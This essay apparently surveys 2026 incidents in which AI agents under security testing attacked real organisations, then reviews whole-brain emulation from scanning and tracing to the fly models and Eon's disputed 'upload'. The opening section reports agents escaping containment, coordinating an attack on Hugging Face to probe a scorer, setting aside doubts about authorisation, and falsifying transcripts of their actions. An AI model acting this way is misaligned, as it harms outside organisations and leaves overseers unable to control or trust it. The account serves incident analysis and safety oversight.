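No person stopped any of these attacks. The registry's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's software, and the research model stopped on its own. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Six of the runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but companies run so many of these tests that even this low rate produces real victims.

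Other developers had the same problem. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, Meta said a misconfiguration had given one of its models unintended internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in an outside service. Irregular was running that test too. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that models under test for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attacked real organisations through Irregular's open connections. The three competing companies shared a weak point, as Ariane 5's twin guidance units did, because they used the same supplier. Irregular published an account of the failure in August but did not say how many attacks there were.

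OpenAI's largest incident was different because the models themselves found a way around their restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests with many agents, which are AI models that complete tasks through long series of actions. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but could install software through an internal company service. During training in May, agents discovered how to use this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. The staff who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand its significance, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

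METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

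Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because the test's makers hadn't realised that some of the target programs couldn't be broken into in the required way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

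The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to accept that none of them saw a problem with what they were doing. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then set the concern aside to pursue its goal. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A month before this reasoning came out, Fortune (2026) gave a milder account, quoting a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and reporting that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

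The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Some agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, when a security alert prompted staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

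### Separating the access from the conduct

In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, people gave the models access by mistake, and the models used it to break into real systems. A weaker model with the same access would probably have accomplished nothing, and a more careful one would have stopped at the first sign that its target was real. In OpenAI's case, the models gained much of the access themselves by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. These flaws were ordinary bugs that made the containment weaker than OpenAI thought, but they did not change what the models were trying to do.

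Two comparisons give some idea of how much the models and their setups each contributed. Anthropic's three models all had internet access they should not have had, and only one stopped after recognising a real target, so the model's conduct made a difference even when the setup was equally bad. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI instead varied the setup. It found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Applying that reduction naively to the Hugging Face attack would give about seven attackers instead of 700. The setup clearly mattered a great deal, although agents that recruit one another may not follow such simple arithmetic.

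Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, arguing that the models' conduct was the main failure at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that an AI fails as soon as it attacks something it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

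Anthropic's explanation, that the models held a false belief about their surroundings, best fits the research model, which stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model found the correct answer and then rejected it after further reasoning. It hardly fits Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising a real company. It explains even less about OpenAI's agents, several of which wrote that the attack was outside their task.

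### The same mistakes with stronger models

None of these errors came close to a catastrophe. The agents took credentials and some private data, but as far as the companies have reported, nobody was hurt. The tests were unusual because developers had told the models to attack something and had removed many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. IBM's Gabe Goodhart thinks much of the coverage overlooked this context. Several of the fixes are simple, such as telling the model exactly which systems it may attack and checking that the network is closed. Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

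One reason to worry is that Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, says in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That count covers only known cases and doesn't show how often agents do these things.

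Concealment has also occurred in practice. OpenAI's agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification was minor, and the agents meant it to fool a scorer that would not have checked. But the investigators relied on those same records and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

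People are about as likely to leave a network connection open for a strong model as for a weak one, so better models don't by themselves make this error rarer. They make it more harmful, because a stronger model can get further through the same opening before anyone reacts. The harm may decrease again if the model is also more careful about what it attacks, and there is a little evidence for this from Anthropic's research model. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

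OpenAI has adopted something similar to the Andon cord its researchers suggested seven years earlier. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been early enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which went on for days. It would have helped less against Mythos 5's software, which was public for only about an hour but still ran on 15 machines.

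## How a brain would be turned into a running program

A setup error can release a working AI system within hours, but copying a brain would take a deliberate effort. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what that effort would require. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use its definitions.

A team would first preserve the brain, slice or swell it, photograph all of it through microscopes, and trace every neuron through the images. It would then have to infer how each part behaves, run the resulting model, give it a body, and compare it with the original. The scan destroys the brain, so the team couldn't go back for anything important it had failed to record.

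Sandberg and Bostrom thought a team could do all this without understanding the brain as a whole. It would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. With both, the team might produce a working mind without knowing how intelligence arises from those parts.

### How much detail to copy

The roadmap depends on scale separation, the assumption that the brain has a cut-off somewhere above the level of atoms and that a model can leave out everything below it. Similarly, a programmer who emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and ignores the electric currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the program only through the bits. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, since small eddies keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains also lack one.

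They listed eleven levels at which the cut-off might lie, with rough estimates of what a human brain would require at each.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in early AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
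| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
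| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6, though two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9. Even levels 4 to 6 span a ten-million-fold range in computing power. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as unresolved, and they think only experiments can settle it.

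How good the copy has to be depends on the kind of emulation wanted. Sandberg and Bostrom's "functional" emulation only has to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns like a human being, but not like any particular person. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the person who was scanned.

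The 2025 report distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces their causes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of that report, gives a short practical checklist for applying this distinction. An emulation must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron as at least a single point, and work at the timescale of spikes. The summary also defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which is stricter than the report's threshold of 90% of neurons.

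A model that passes the checklist is only a candidate, because its faithfulness to a real brain must be judged separately. The checklist also leaves out plasticity, so a model that never learned anything could apparently pass. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, sets a stricter standard in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks a viable emulation must include activity-driven changes in wiring, as well as hormones and similar influences, and he knows of no existing model with all the components on his list.

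### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Preservation comes first because brain tissue decays. In animals, researchers fix the brain's structure by pumping chemicals through it as they kill the animal, and then they remove the brain. No known method could scan a living human brain in enough detail, so a person who wanted a copy would have to give up their original brain.

The microscope then has to resolve the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and the gaps at synapses. These axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gaps are 20 to 30. This requires voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, about 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels.

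An ordinary light microscope can't resolve anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, which is why nearly all existing wiring maps come from electron microscopes. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe two ways of using them. A machine can cut the tissue into slices a thousandth of the thickness of a hair and photograph each one. Or it can photograph the top of a solid block, shave that layer off and photograph the next.

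The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 beams and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Stoppages and sample changes reduce the long-run average to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels a second, twenty of these microscopes would need about four years to image one mouse brain.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary laboratory light microscope can see finer detail. A team soaks a thin section of brain in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, leaving its parts up to 24 times as far apart. The procedure takes four or five days, and the microscope can then see details that were about 15 nanometres across before the swelling.

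A version called LICONN resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that its reconstructions are about as accurate as those from electron microscopes. But it images only 17 million voxels a second. Its developers needed six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. It is slow partly because they used a cheap, standard microscope, and faster optics should help.

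The main attraction of expansion is that researchers can attach coloured labels to particular proteins and see them in the same picture as the wiring. These labels show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. They can also reveal gap junctions, direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

X-rays go through much thicker samples, so the tissue needs less slicing. An Asian-Pacific consortium of X-ray facilities plans to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which will show cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses.

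### Tracing the neurons

Next, software has to follow each neuron from picture to picture. An axon one millimetre long runs through about 50,000 pictures taken 20 nanometres apart. If the software averaged one mistake per 50,000 pictures, it would have a 37% chance of tracing that axon without a mistake. Some axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two different neurons, and people correct these mistakes in a step called proofreading. Pyramidal cells in the mouse cortex are among the hardest to trace, and proofreading one takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex surgically removed from an epilepsy patient, experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron. The first release included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At three and a half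 hours each, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

Google Research's PATHFINDER, an AI system, automates much of this. It generates many possible ways of assembling the fragments, then uses a second model with a wider view to judge which assemblies look like real neurons. Its developers report that it lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think this gain would greatly lower the cost of the work if it holds up on other kinds of data.

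Protein barcodes avoid the tracing problem by labelling each neuron chemically. Viruses carry genes for a random combination of marker proteins into each neuron, which then makes those proteins along its branches. If two fragments show the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the slice between them is missing or torn. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 combinations, or about 33.5 million. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a code, but this causes confusion mainly when two neurons with the same code touch. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this would affect about 10 million neurons out of 80 billion, and that position would help tell many of them apart.

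Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for delivering them reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells from the bloodstream. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death.

| Method | Resolution | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Below 10 nanometres within a slice; depth depends on its thickness | 100–200 million voxels a second | $0.5–10 million per advanced microscope, and about as much again in maintenance over 3–5 years |
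| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nanometres sideways, 50 in depth | 17 million voxels a second | Uses a standard light microscope, which is far cheaper |
| Protein barcodes | Depends on the microscope; they identify cells | Several rounds of staining and imaging | No established figure; the aim is to avoid proofreading |
| Automated tracing (PATHFINDER) | Depends on the images | About 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour | Experts expect such tools to bring a hard mouse neuron from $400 to under $100 |

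### The price of a wiring map

According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost another $7–21 billion. It thought the project could take up to 17 years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the proofreading would cost about $100 to $300 per neuron.

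Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. He credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER.

Nearly all of the savings has to come from proofreading, which made up nearly all of the cost. Dividing $7–21 billion by PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain gives $83–250 million, which alone brings the total down to hundreds of millions. Barcodes would have to save more, and cheaper light microscopes would have to cut the cost of imaging. The arithmetic is plausible, but the savings may not combine this way, because PATHFINDER's developers measured their gain on high-quality electron microscope images, while Schons's plan uses light microscopes on swollen tissue. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by any method. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that, at 2025 proofreading costs, mapping one could cost upwards of $1 billion.

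A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. A 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI strategy converts this into microscope-years, the work of one microscope running for a year. Its figures are one author's rough estimates, made with the help of an AI model that wrote most of the appendices containing the calculations.

Electron microscopes at their present speed would need about 190,000 microscope-years, at a cost on the order of $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, so the memo's figure of 190,000 is at least roughly right. LICONN at its present speed would need about 900,000 microscope-years.

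The memo's optimistic estimate is 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion. It assumes that someone will combine LICONN's resolution with the speed of existing light microscopes that record voxels 56 times as fast, but whose images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. Finishing in a year would then require a large but conceivable factory, with 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 people to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue.

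Storage looks manageable by comparison. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while the world's storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. But existing compression can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. That would bring them down to about 20 exabytes, which the largest data centre operators could store.

### What the wiring leaves out

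Even a complete, error-free map would lack most of the chemistry, including receptor types, that determines how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires. Jain and Lichtman add that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without leaving a visible trace in its structure.

Researchers can recover some of this indirectly. In the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, and expansion microscopy can label receptors. For the rest, researchers can record neurons in a living animal and adjust the model's unknown values until its activity matches the recording. Often several sets of values match equally well. Researchers can narrow the choice by switching individual neurons on and off with light, which shows how each one affects the others.

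No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each cell's individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. They want researchers to work out how structure determines function in worms, flies and young fish, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. It is hard to think of a better plan, but it assumes that the lessons carry over from a fish to a human, and people won't be able to check this directly across a whole human brain.

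The largest gap is in the update rules, which determine how a brain learns. In a common model, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The simple version of this rule can't account for the effects of rapid bursts or different firing rates. Other changes take minutes or hours, and connections can take weeks to grow or disappear.

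To measure these rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same synapses in an intact brain for days, at a resolution of tens of nanometres. Microscopes with that resolution need dead tissue, so each sample shows only a single moment, and researchers would have to infer the rules by comparing samples from different brains.

The memo suggests growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, and fixing them at different times to see what has changed. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. Simulating the chemistry of a synapse would yield more information per run, but each run would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a physical measurement. One reason for optimism, according to the memo, is that most differences between people probably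 lie in their wiring. If so, researchers could work out the rules once and reuse them for everyone.

Many models have fixed synapses, which avoids the problem. A human brain model of this kind might react sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories, so it would fall short of even Sandberg and Bostrom's generic human emulation. A model with the wrong learning rules would at least change with experience, though perhaps not as the person would have.

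### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed for a model of moderate complexity. It divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use, but leaves out long-term learning. The memo's author multiplied their costs per part by the number of parts in a human brain:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second
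- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

The total is still about 1.4 × 10^19, because synapses account for 98% of it. An H100, a chip made by Nvidia for AI work, can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. Its advertised speed is much higher, but only for the dense matrix arithmetic of AI models. Dividing gives

1.4 × 10^19 ÷ 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 209,000

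or about 200,000 chips to run one brain at normal speed.

The number of chips depends heavily on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves estimated that level 5 would need 10^22 operations a second, or about 150 million chips by the same division.

The memo's author thinks 200,000 is too high because most of the updates in the calculation are unnecessary. It updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at about 8 operations each time. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates happen when no new spike has arrived. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the last spike. Each of these updates takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

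The saving on synapses is therefore 800-fold, but the neurons still need 3.0 × 10^17 operations. Allowing for that and for the work of passing spikes between chips, the author expects the whole model to need 10 to 50 times less computing power. Including long-term learning roughly doubles the starting figure, to 3 × 10^19, which a 25-fold saving reduces to 1.2 × 10^18. An H100 is about twice as fast at lower numerical precision, so around 9,000 chips could do the arithmetic. The memo's figure is 5,000, apparently because the author counted the gain from lower precision twice, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.

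It makes no difference because memory now sets the limit. A quiet synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store its strength, its connections and its recent history, ready for the next spike. At 32 bytes for each of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, this comes to more than 5 petabytes. Lower precision might reduce it to 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so

3.5 × 10^15 ÷ 8 × 10^10 ≈ 44,000

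This gives the upper end of the author's revised range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The lower figures assume that the model can discard many of its weakest synapses without harm, which would cut the memory needed to between 1 and 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this, so the upper end is safer to rely on. The count also depends on how much memory each chip has. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store the full 3.5 petabytes.

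Memory will probably remain a constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of computing hardware has roughly tripled every two years, while memory has improved much more slowly.

An emulation would cost $40,000 an hour at the memo's central figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour. The author doubts that it could run at more than about five times human speed, because the chips have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at higher speeds they would not have enough time to do so. Existing work is far behind this. A simulation published in 2024, with 86 billion far simpler neurons on about 14,000 chips, ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

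### A body and a check against the original

A brain without senses or muscles has nothing to react to, so the program needs at least a virtual body. This body turns simulated sights and sounds into nerve signals, and the brain's outgoing signals into movement. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They estimated that simulating a body with some 600 muscles would take about 10^14 operations a second, and that surroundings that seem real to all the senses would take several times that. Today a handful of H100s could do this, alongside the thousands needed to run the brain.

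A person's own body may matter more than these small numbers imply. People tune their movements to the length and weight of their limbs, and their hormones affect their mood and drives. But people who lose limbs, receive donated organs or hear through electronic implants remain recognisably themselves. An emulation that could learn could presumably adjust to a new body too, but one with frozen synapses could not.

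The last step is to check the copy. It can't be expected to match the original exactly, because small errors grow and even the same brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed accepting any error smaller than the brain's natural noise. One existing benchmark, ZAPBench, gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from a young zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next thirty, across more than 70,000 neurons. Another proposal is to put the virtual animal in unfamiliar surroundings and see whether anyone can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. A model could pass such a test without working the way the brain does, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want to compare how the model and the animal respond when someone interferes with particular neurons.

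Most of these checks would be unavailable for a human brain, because there would be no complete recording of the neurons and no original left to test beside the copy. The person's friends could question the copy, and a team could compare its answers with diaries and old interviews. Faults in how the copy learned could take weeks or months to appear. The memo therefore proposes that the team copy at least one whole mouse, and preferably several, before it destroys a human brain.

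## How far brain models have come, from worm to human

Nobody has yet taken an animal through that whole process, from preserved tissue to a running copy checked against the original. Researchers have finished different steps in different animals. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) reviews the results and concludes that no existing model is fully biologically accurate. Most of the figures below come from that review, with those for the fly's wiring updated to 2026.

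| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All | About 50% | Whole nervous system with a body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | In progress | About 80% | How sight guides swimming |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, with nerve cord | All | About 1% | Whole brain with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 cubic millimetre | About 2% | Part of the visual cortex |
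| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre | About 0% | Very large networks with assumed wiring |

The recording column gives the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded at single-cell resolution. Many of these recordings are too slow or too short to support a good model. Researchers have mapped all of the fly's wiring but have recorded hardly any of its neurons. In the fish, they have recorded most of the neurons and are still tracing the wiring.

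### The worm and the fish

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a transparent roundworm a millimetre long, since 1986. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the diagram with models of the worm's body mechanics and its ion channels, the pores that let electric current in and out of a neuron. BAAIWorm, a newer model by Chinese researchers, added sensory feedback to crawling, so the simulated worm's movements change what it senses and its senses change how it moves. But Schons reports that these models show few behaviours and often get them wrong. A real worm explores, gathers with others to feed, and learns to associate smells with experiences.

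Sceptics about brain emulation argue that there is little reason to expect a digital mouse when forty years with a complete diagram of the worm's brain haven't produced a convincing digital worm. Schons points out that worm modelling has had little money, and that no computational model of a worm existed in 2005.

A referee for the journal eLife, reviewing an experiment called *The digital sphinx* (2026), noted that the worm's wiring diagram, though called "complete", is unsigned, meaning that it doesn't distinguish connections that excite the next neuron from those that inhibit it. A modeller has to get that information elsewhere or guess. So the worm is good evidence that a wiring map isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence about how hard modelling a brain would be with the rest of the data.

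Zebrafish larvae are also transparent, which is why researchers can record so many of their neurons. One model, simZFish, links a simple network to a virtual eye and body, and its builders have put it in a robot that swims in real water. The model covers only the fish's responses to what it sees. The scientists behind the latest fly map want to map a larval zebrafish and an adult of another small fish species next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

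### What the fly's wiring predicts

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton, published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. People spent 33 person-years proofreading it, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

That map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but two maps published in 2026 include it. On 8 June, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain and cord together. The team found that local circuits near the limbs, rather than a single command centre in the brain, often control a behaviour, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. On 3 September, another team published a map of the male's nervous system, which allows the first synapse-by-synapse comparison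 of male and female brains, as MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) explains.

The best-known model built on FlyWire is deliberately crude. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, represented 127,400 neurons as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Each unit has a voltage, which incoming spikes push up or down and which leaks back toward its resting level in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires and resets. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

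w = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of a single synapse. W is the same everywhere in the brain, and it was the only free parameter in the model. The other electrical properties came from earlier studies of flies, and the signs came from software that predicts which signalling substance each neuron releases. Every neuron is silent until the experimenter switches some of them on.

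Shiu and colleagues switched on the neurons that taste sugar. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The researchers then randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. MN9 became active in every run with the correct wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the shuffled wiring.

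In a harder test, the team switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies whose neurons they had genetically altered to respond to light. The model predicted that 11 of the types would activate MN9, and 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. It predicted no effect from the other 95 types, but 4 of them also made the flies lift it.

The paper describes this as accuracy of more than 90%. Other accounts give either 91%, which matches the 10 of 11 positive predictions that were right, or 95%, which matches the 101 of all 106 predictions that were right. Futurism presented 95% as the model's accuracy in predicting the motor behaviour of a simulated fly, but the test measured only whether switching on one kind of neuron moves one mouthpart.

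A model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%, compared with 95% for Shiu's model, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. It is more impressive that Shiu's model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm. The result also depended on how fast the team made the neurons fire. At 200 spikes a second instead of 50, the model produced five more false alarms.

In a separate test of ten cell types already known to help start feeding, the model correctly had all ten respond to sugar but failed to predict that two of them, Phantom and Usnea, can trigger feeding by themselves. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits others, so in a real fly it may work by lifting that inhibition. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent to begin with, which leaves no inhibition to lift. Usnea appears to depend on neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules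 that the model leaves out. When the team disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as though Usnea had stopped working.

Training can also fill in missing biological details. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 64 types of neuron that help a fly see motion. The network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from wiring data. The team didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong each type of synapse is, so they left these as 734 adjustable numbers. Without the wiring data, they would have needed well over a million. They then trained the network to detect the direction of motion in video clips.

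The training data contained no recordings from flies, but the trained networks behaved much like fly neurons. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The team trained 50 versions of the network, and the ten best together got all 32 right. They also correctly identified the cells that detect the direction of movement. When the team kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the network still did well on brightening and darkening but poorly on direction. Training without detailed wiring also failed, so the model needed both the wiring and the training.

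This approach requires knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies extensively and could define it as a task for a computer. But flies do much more than detect motion, and it's hard to see what the equivalent task would be for most of a mouse's brain.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. It walks around a sandpit, stops to clean itself, finds a piece of banana and eats, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". The posts drew millions of views. Eon says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded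 to a computer*.

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Eon had combined existing parts. The brain was the model by Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. Lappalainen's model supplied the vision. The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real one.

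When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program switches on sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control steering, another sets walking speed, others start grooming, and one called MN9 starts feeding. The program passes this activity to controllers in the body, which had already learned to imitate a fly's movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, the fly's sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

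A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used a handful and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The account calls the activity in the vision model "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influenced what the virtual fly did. The same activity lights up in the video, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The virtual fly can't form long-term memories, and Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

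Eon was candid about nearly all of this in its account, and warned readers not to take the results as proof that wiring alone can recover everything a fly does. But far more people saw the announcement than the account, and critics objected mostly to the announcement.

One of them, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was an adviser to Eon. He wrote that his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and that the company had ignored it, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The economist Robin Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted the comment. In a longer public statement, Hayworth called the video misleading. He argued that fly researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one will probably take years and possibly decades.

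Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that Eon hadn't explained its 91% figure and should have tested the virtual fly against real behaviour. He also pointed out that the virtual fly doesn't fly. The 91% figure matches Shiu's result of 10 correct predictions out of 11, so it may well come from there. If so, the figure applies to the brain model alone, before Eon attached a body.

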